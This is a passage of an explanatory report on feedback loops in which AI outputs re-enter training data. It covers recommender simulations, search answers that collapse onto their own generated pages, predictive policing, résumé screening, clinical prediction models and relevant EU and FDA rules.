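If the rule for how simulated users respond is slightly wrong, a single test gives a slightly wrong result. In a feedback loop, that result becomes training data for the next cycle, and the rule then introduces the same error again.

Suppose that spicy products fill 20% of a customer's page and that she accepts half of all other suggestions. After each cycle, the grocer gives spicy products the same share of the page as they had of her latest purchases. The ratio of spicy to other products on the page then follows the rule

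next ratio = current ratio × (acceptance rate for spicy products ÷ acceptance rate for others)

The real customer accepts 48% of spicy suggestions, and the simulated one accepts 52%. The table shows the spicy share of the page:

| | Start | After 1 cycle | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customer (48%) | 20.0% | 19.4% | 16.9% | 14.3% | 10.0% |
| Simulated customer (52%) | 20.0% | 20.6% | 23.3% | 27.0% | 35.4% |

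After one cycle the two pages are almost the same, so anyone comparing them then would probably accept the simulation. After ten cycles, the simulated page has nearly twice as many spicy products as the real one. The simulation also gets the direction wrong, showing amplification where the real loop is correcting itself. The pages would separate more slowly if the shop kept its older data.

The same error matters more when feedback is stronger. In Hardt's sales equation, increasing the feedback strength *b* from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the final forecast only from 0.40 to 0.44 jars a month, but increasing it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the forecast from 2 jars to 4. Simulations are therefore least reliable for strong feedback loops, which cause the most concern.

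Simulated users who accept suggestions too readily can understate a feedback loop, so researchers can't assume they provide a worst case. Suppose spicy products start at 20% of a customer's page, and she accepts 10% of spicy suggestions and 5% of the others. The ratio of spicy products to others doubles in every cycle, and spicy products fill 67% of her page after three. If a simulated customer instead accepts 60% of spicy suggestions and 55% of the others, the spicy share reaches only 25%.

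### Comparing designs without forecasting

Most researchers who run simulations don't claim to forecast. For example, *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* presents RecLoop's results as a comparison of recommenders under the same artificial feedback, not as an estimate of the size of real-world effects.

RecLoop cites earlier work on language models as users, such as Agent4Rec, instead of calibrating its simulated customers against real behavior. In the film test by Bougie and colleagues, Agent4Rec's simulated users recognized only 21% of the right films when one in ten was right. RecLoop could have run a similar check by holding back each customer's last real purchase and counting how often the simulated customer picked it from a list of five. It is also unclear whether the simulated customers had to choose a product. The main text has them choose one in each cycle,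 but the printed prompt also lets them choose none, and the paper doesn't report how often they did.

A simulation with unrealistic users can still compare two designs correctly if the users' faults affect both designs about equally. There is some evidence that this happens. Bougie and colleagues simulated 55 past experiments in which real users of a food recommendation platform had seen different versions of the system. Their simulated users predicted the effect on the number of pages people visited better than earlier simulators did. They then used the simulation to choose settings for a live system. Real users viewed a larger share of its recommendations (0.589) than they did with settings chosen using a standard accuracy score (0.535). These results support using simulations to rank designs by users' immediate reactions, but the ranking could change after ten rounds of retraining.

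The defense fails when the simulated users' faults favor one design. If simulated customers volunteer every detail at once, as in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, an agent that asks good questions scores little better than one that asks none. If simulated listeners keep their early tastes, a recommender that sticks to old favorites will look better than one that helps people find new music.

A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, as Williams and colleagues did for manipulation. But it is weak evidence about real users if the result is already built into the rule for how simulated users respond. For example, if simulated users accept everything, the simulation can't show whether real people would resist.

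### Checks that help

Researchers can fit a simulation to early data and test it on a later period, as the Delft study did. They should also report how well a forecast of no change would have done. Barlacchi and colleagues took the timing and size of each simulated basket from real records of the same days, so they could also compare its contents with those of the real basket. The share of accepted recommendations that best reproduced the real baskets would roughly indicate which of their scenarios is realistic.

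Running the same loop with several response rules shows which conclusions depend on the choice of rule. The rules should include a simple formula and different language models, because models can share a bias. Most of the general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tested made the agent look more successful than it was, so a majority vote among them would also have overstated its success.

Some checking with people is therefore necessary, but the check can be small. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing designs broadly in simulation, then having people complete a selection of easy and hard tasks to see whether the designs rank the same way. They also advise improving a simulator with one set of human data and testing it with another. But estimating one acceptance rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 independent responses, and in the spicy food example, a difference of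 two points could be enough to make a stable page change steadily.

When the simulation models a feedback loop, the trial should also cover pages from late in the simulation. A response rule fitted to today's page may fail on the tenth cycle's page, which is much narrower and which no customer has yet seen. The grocer could show that page to volunteers and compare their choices with the simulated ones. But these volunteers would not have experienced the previous nine cycles, so at least some participants would have to stay for several rounds.

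## How far the methods carry over to other uses

Most of the long simulations of deployed products are of software that recommends films, groceries, music or restaurants. Researchers in other fields could borrow the simulations' procedure (replay a log, insert the system's output, retrain, repeat), their measures, such as the popularity gap, or their findings. Park and colleagues don't claim that any of these apply outside recommendation, and they mention "other iterative LLM-powered systems" only as future work.

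Whether the procedure carries over depends mostly on what the log contains and on when anyone learns the true outcome:

| Use | What counts as an interaction | What re-enters training | When the true outcome is known | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | A click, purchase or play | The log of choices | The choice at once, satisfaction later or never | Users, and sellers whose items nobody sees |
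| Search with generated answers | A question, an answer and the pages it cites | Web pages written with earlier answers, even without retraining | When someone checks a fact; never for "best of" questions | Searchers, and businesses the answers leave out |
| Chat assistants | A conversation or a rating | Chats, ratings and answers that users post | Often never, because users don't report back | Users and the people around them |
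| Clinical decision support | An alert or draft, and what staff do with it | Treatments, outcomes and AI-drafted notes | Hours to years later, and only for the treatment given | Patients, who rarely use the software themselves |
| Predictive policing | A patrol sent to a district | Crimes recorded there | Never, for crimes that nobody reports or discovers | Residents of districts with too many or too few patrols |
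| Hiring | A screened or ranked application | Employers' decisions and the performance of people hired | Months or years later, and only for people hired | Rejected applicants |

Recommendation is the easy case because a purchase is both the user's response and the outcome the model predicts. Simulated purchases can therefore supply everything the next model needs. In the other fields, even the interaction can be hard to define. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) studies a language model in routine clinical use and predicts which answers users will reject, based on their sparse feedback. This feedback is available quickly, but users may reject correct answers.

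### Where people go

The procedure carries over well to apps that suggest places to visit. In *The urban impact of AI*, Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026) simulated 1,083 New Yorkers using check-ins from the app Foursquare. They trained a recommender on 210 days of data and replayed the next 94 days. Each simulated person went to the same category of venue at the same time as their real counterpart, but the simulation chose the specific venue. The simulated person followed a recommendation with a set probability, and otherwise returned to a familiar place or explored a new one. The researchers retrained the recommender every week and ran each setting five times.

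Every recommender made individuals spread their visits more evenly. With MultiVAE, the algorithm with the strongest effects, the average individual Gini coefficient fell from about 0.2 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.09 when everybody did, while the coefficient for visits across the whole city rose by about 47%, to 0.7. This is the same diversity paradox seen in the shopping simulations. It didn't appear with ItemKNN, which recommends venues similar to those a person already visits and reduced inequality in visits across the city by about 7%.

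LightGCN also slightly reduced inequality between venues, except when everyone followed every recommendation. But in the 2025 shopping simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, it made total sales more unequal. Distance is one possible reason for the difference. A shop can recommend the same coffee to everybody, but Mauro and colleagues' recommender could suggest only venues of the right kind within a certain radius of the person. If so, even a finding about one algorithm needs to be tested again in each new setting.

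### Search engines that read their own answers

Many search products now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant pages and a language model writes an answer from them. People use these answers to write new pages, which the software may find later. This feedback loop can run even if nobody retrains the model.

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated the loop with 1,019 questions. A model answered each question ten times from real web pages, then expanded one answer into an article. The researchers added the article to the pool of pages, searched the pool again and repeated the process for up to 30 rounds. For questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", they counted the answers as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same people or products. For more general questions, every pair of answers they checked had to be paraphrases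 of each other.

In the largest test, which used GPT-5.2 and 742 questions of the first kind, the share of questions that had collapsed rose from 7% at the start to 74% at the end. Across all designs and models, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. Answers did not collapse when the researchers added no articles, so this is amplification in the strict sense, at least inside the simulation. In a faster version of the test, replacing a single page with the model's article caused 22.8% of questions to collapse by the next round, and replacing every page caused 28.7% to collapse.

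Collapsed answers can be arbitrary, though they aren't necessarily wrong. In nine separate runs of the Twitch question, different streamers remained each time. The same thing happens in the lock-in theorem, where beliefs become fixed around early chance events.

The simulation is harsher than the web in one way, because only the model publishes new pages. After 30 rounds, the model has written almost three quarters of a pool that started with ten real pages. Druck and Smith also found that a model cites its own articles more often than pages apparently written by other AI systems, even after they controlled for quality. A web full of text from many competing models might therefore collapse more slowly than their pool did. They estimate that pages at least partly generated by AI made up 38.9% of those ChatGPT cited for their questions in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Those figures come from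 a detection program and don't show which model wrote the pages.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured exposure and accuracy instead. For each of 1,000 questions, they started with ten real web pages and added one AI-written page per round for 20 rounds. By the end, AI-written pages made up 67% of the pool but 81% of the top ten results under BM25, a standard method that ranks pages by matching words. Answer accuracy barely changed, from 68.2% to 67.7%, so a company that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the shift toward AI-written sources.

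AI-written pages took about 14 percentage points more of the top places than the 67% expected if the ranking had ignored authorship and quality. This works like a popularity gap for search, since it compares what the system shows with what is available. But the researchers had told the model to write like a specialist in search rankings and to include keywords from the real pages. Its pages were also correct more often than the real ones (67% versus 52%), so a good ranking method would tend to favor them. Because the model wrote from the real pages and never from its own earlier answers, the experiment shows how generated text gains exposure but doesn't include a complete feedback loop.

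Yu and colleagues also tested pages with deliberately false facts. BM25 gave these pages 19% of the top places in the last round, while a language model used for ranking gave them almost none. The same language model had given ordinary AI-written pages 80% of the top places, so filtering out false pages does little to preserve variety.

### Policing and hiring

In 2018, Ensign and colleagues published a mathematical model of feedback loops in predictive policing. In the model, police send patrols where the records show the most crime, and the patrols add the crime they find to those records. A district that receives no patrols produces no new records, however much crime it has.

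Suppose two districts each start with 100 recorded crimes, and a patrol finds 20% more crime per visit in district A than in district B. Each day, the chance of a patrol going to A equals A's share of the records. On average, A's record then grows by

(A's share of records) × (crimes found per visit to A)

and B's by the corresponding amount. In percentage terms, A's record grows 1.2 times as fast as B's. By the time B has 1,000 recorded crimes, A has about 1,580, or 61% of the total. When B has 10,000, A has about 25,000, or 72%, and its share keeps rising toward 100%. A's true share is only 55%.

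The repair is to count each discovered crime in inverse proportion to the chance that a patrol was there to find it. The first term in the formula then cancels out and A's share settles at 55%. Ensign and colleagues likewise showed that changing the system's input data can stop the runaway loop. The repair needs a record of how likely each patrol was, and it fails for a district that patrols never visit. Crimes that residents report also help because they reach the records without a patrol, although people in some districts may report less than in others.

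Hiring has a similar gap, since an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. Published evidence on language models in hiring mostly covers a single round. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether language models favor résumés they wrote. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people with human-written résumés.

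This would become a feedback loop if applicants learned which model to use, or if the employer trained its next screening model on the shortlisted résumés. Both are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. The result resembles the source bias that Zhou and colleagues found for product descriptions, which grew in a simulated loop. This similarity makes it worth studying feedback loops in hiring, but the product result can't replace such a study, because shoppers click again within minutes, while an employer may not have another vacancy for a year.

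Research on job centers comes closer to studying a feedback loop. Rodemann and colleagues use German labor market records from 1975 to 2017 to study predictions of long-term unemployment. Job centers offer scarce training places to people with a high predicted risk. If the training works, those people find jobs sooner and the predictions look wrong. But job centers use predictions to choose whom to help, while employers usually use them to choose whom to exclude, so the bias in the next round of data could be in the opposite direction.

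### Clinical models that change their own data

If a model warns that a patient may die and doctors save her, her record pairs a dangerous pattern with survival. A model later trained on such records may underestimate how dangerous the pattern is.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using records of 130,000 patients. In one test, they divided intensive care admissions into ten periods and trained a model to predict deaths. In each new period, they changed some of the deaths it had correctly predicted to survivals, then retrained it. They set the model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it did not flag. When 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, specificity after one retraining was 0.27, compared with 0.44 when warnings had no effect. Performance roughly stabilized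 at a lower level after one or two retrainings.

I.M. Matters (2023) reports that in the published version of the study, specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining, depending on the conditions.

Neglect may cause some of this loss. The researchers also assumed that staff neglect patients the model predicts will survive, and changed 1% of correctly predicted survivals to deaths. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die and the model flags 90 of them. Saving 5% of those 90 prevents between four and five deaths. With a specificity of 0.44, the model correctly clears 396 survivors, and neglect turns about four of them into deaths. Neglect therefore changes nearly as many records as the successful warnings do. It may also do more damage, because to catch 90% of deaths again, the next model has to flag patients who look almost healthy, including many who survive. A run without neglect would separate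 the two effects.

One model can also spoil another model's training data. In a second test, Vaid and colleagues simulated a warning system for kidney injury and then trained a new model to predict deaths. At the lowest setting, the kidney warnings changed the records of only 18 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, yet the new model's specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63. So few changes would not normally have such a large effect, so chance or the neglect assumption may have contributed.

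Other studies disagree about whether frequent retraining helps. According to the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), one study of intensive care records found that repeated updates may increase false alarms even while a common accuracy score looks stable, and that training on all past data is safer than updating on recent data alone. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports that half-yearly retraining raised the same score from 0.875 to 0.893 over six simulated years. Retraining can keep a model up to date, but it can also train the model on outcomes that its own warnings changed. Which effect is larger probably depends on how often staff act on the predictions. Many hospitals may not have reached this problem yet, since another review, *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, suggests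 that models in use often have no plan for updates.

Language models increasingly help write medical records, which adds a feedback loop through the text of those records. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on real clinical documents, then trained each later generation only on text from the one before, starting from the same original model each time. In radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200 by the fourth generation, and masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports. The rate of false reassurance, where a model reports no problem despite a life-threatening condition, tripled to 40%.

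These results agree with earlier work on model collapse, including its findings on remedies. Producing more synthetic text didn't help, while mixing in real records and filtering for quality preserved much of the variety. The main experiment therefore shows the worst case, a hospital where no human observation enters the training data.

Measures need checking in each field. In one study, researchers repeated an experiment with a larger model and notes on glaucoma patients, and the vocabulary more than tripled. A general test of diversity would have scored this as an improvement, but many of the new words were irrelevant, and terms for distinguishing types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer.

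### Rebuilding the replay for a clinical assistant

To see where the replay design stops working, suppose a hospital wants to test an assistant that reads the records of patients with a serious infection and recommends treatment A or B. The hospital plans to retrain the assistant every three months on the latest records.

The first steps carry over with small changes. The hospital takes all records up to a cutoff date as the first training set and divides the following two years into eight periods. EchoTrace keeps only users who appear both before and after the cutoff, but most patients come to the hospital with a new problem, so the hospital simulation has to include patients who first appear after the cutoff. The simulation keeps the real admission dates and the real number of treatment decisions per patient. The mixing coefficient, α, becomes the share of decisions in which the doctor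 follows the assistant.

The next step is to insert the assistant's choices into the log. In these invented records for the first period, doctors gave B mainly to the sickest patients:

| Doctors gave | Assistant recommends | Patients | Deaths in the record | Outcome of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 400 | 40 | Known |
| A | B | 400 | 40 | Unknown |
| B | B | 100 | 40 | Known |
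| B | A | 100 | 40 | Unknown |

Replacing rice with chili oil in a shop's log gives a complete new entry, but replacing A with B here leaves the outcome missing, because nobody knows whether those 400 patients would have lived or died on B. The replay therefore cannot continue past this point for half of the patients.

The simplest response, changing the treatment and keeping the old outcome, is very misleading. In the real records, 40% of patients on B died (80 of 200), compared with 10% of those on A (80 of 800). After the replacement at α = 1, each treatment has 500 patients and 80 deaths, or 16%. Treatment B now looks less than half as deadly as before, though no patient's treatment or outcome has actually changed. The retrained assistant would probably recommend B more often, which would look like a feedback loop but be an artifact of the simulation.

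The hospital could instead use only the patients for whom the doctors and the assistant agreed. But these patients may differ from the rest, and complete agreement is rare when treatment involves many decisions. If the two agree on 90% of decisions, and each agreement is independent of the others, only 35% of records still match after ten decisions. After the first disagreement, the blood tests in the record also reflect a treatment that the simulated patient didn't receive.

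A statistical method called off-policy evaluation partly solves this problem. It uses records of decisions made under an old policy to estimate how a new one would have performed. In its simplest form, it gives more weight to patients whose treatment matches the new policy's choice but was unusual under the old one. If the new policy would choose B for a certain kind of patient, but doctors gave it to only one in 20, each patient who received B counts as 20. The estimate fails if doctors never gave B to such patients, or if they chose it for reasons missing from the records, such as how ill someone looked.

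*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reduces the first problem by keeping the assistant close to what clinicians already do. A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes several treatments, and a second program picks the one with the best predicted outcome. The number of proposals limits how far the choices can differ from the clinicians' own. On intensive care records not used in training, the estimated outcomes were better than those of both the imitating model and the clinicians, but the method was not used to treat new patients.

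*APRIL* (2025) fills the gaps by using a language model to predict what a patient's potassium or sodium level would have been under another treatment. This improved the estimates most where the new decisions differed strongly from the old ones. But it has worked only for outcomes that depend on a single measurement, and survival depends on more than one. If a replay included retraining, the method would also put one model's predictions into another model's training data, creating the kind of loop the simulation is supposed to test.

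Off-policy evaluation can reveal harm to some users that an average hides. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applied it to the logs of a health coach built on a language model. Heavy use of the coach's software tools gave the best average result but harmed users who knew little about health and were very confident in managing their own. The sample was small, and this method, too, compares ways of using a model that is not retrained.

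The repair becomes less reliable over several cycles. If doctors come to trust the assistant and give the treatment it advises against to only one patient in 100 instead of one in 20, each of those patients has to count as 100 instead of 20. The estimate then depends on a handful of people. As the assistant gains influence, its records therefore contain less evidence about the treatments it advises against.

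Another option is to assume an effect, as Vaid and colleagues did. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* uses two adjustable numbers: the chance that a warning leads to extra treatment and the chance that the treatment prevents harm. As both approached 1, the model's measured accuracy fell sharply, although the model hadn't changed. The hospital could run its replay over a range of such values and report which conclusions hold throughout. This would be a useful stress test, but it couldn't establish which values are true.

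Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, recommend trials that randomly assign whole units or hospitals to use a model or do without it. Such trials are slow, and the model may be out of date before they end. To study a feedback loop, they would also have to continue through several model updates, with the control hospitals' records kept out of the training data.

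Two parts of the replay still work for the hospital. First, it can compare how often the assistant recommends each treatment with how often doctors chose it, and measure how often the assistant gives different recommendations for identical records. Neither measure requires data on patient outcomes. Second, it can insert the assistant's written notes into later records to see whether errors spread, as long as the notes don't influence treatment. Measuring the fabrication rate requires more care here, because the records used as the reference may already contain AI-written notes. Laboratory results would be a safer reference.

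Measures of accuracy can also mislead, as with the mortality model whose predictions led doctors to withdraw treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a transplant patient with lung failure. The hospital reserves a form of life support for patients with at least a 10% chance, so she doesn't receive it, and she dies. After several such deaths, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for patients like her. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that such harmful models can still accurately separate high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment. It also shows that if a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after deployment, the model has changed nothing and is useless for treatment decisions.

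### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming feedback loops. Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". They must also address any such loops with suitable measures. The article doesn't prescribe a simulation, a number of cycles or a limit on how much a bias may grow.

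The Act lists software that screens job applicants as high-risk, and it generally treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside safety assessment. Ordinary shopping recommenders and general chat assistants usually fall outside this category. The entries on policing don't mention software that ranks districts by expected crime, the type Ensign and colleagues studied. It is also debatable whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it privately and releases a new version twice a year, although the feedback loop would be much the same.

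Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from August 2, 2026 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers can find the date that applies to them in the latest consolidated text.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their risks to users and society. Mauro and colleagues point out that Google Maps is one of these platforms. In July 2025, the Commission published rules on how approved researchers can access platforms' data, which could eventually let outsiders study a real feedback loop instead of a simulated one.

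In the United States, a law passed in December 2022 allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" and, once it is approved, can make the changes it covers without a new application each time. Under FDA guidance finalized in December 2024 and updated in August 2025, a plan should describe the changes, explain how they will be made and tested, and assess their risks. These plans are optional and the guidance isn't binding. The law doesn't mention feedback loops, and it doesn't apply to some decision support software that lets clinicians independently review the basis of its advice.

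A plan could still require the manufacturer to record which patients' treatment the model influenced, and to keep a comparison group. Without those, the wrong update could pass an ordinary accuracy test. The life-support model would pass, while a model that warns of septic shock early enough for doctors to prevent it might fail.
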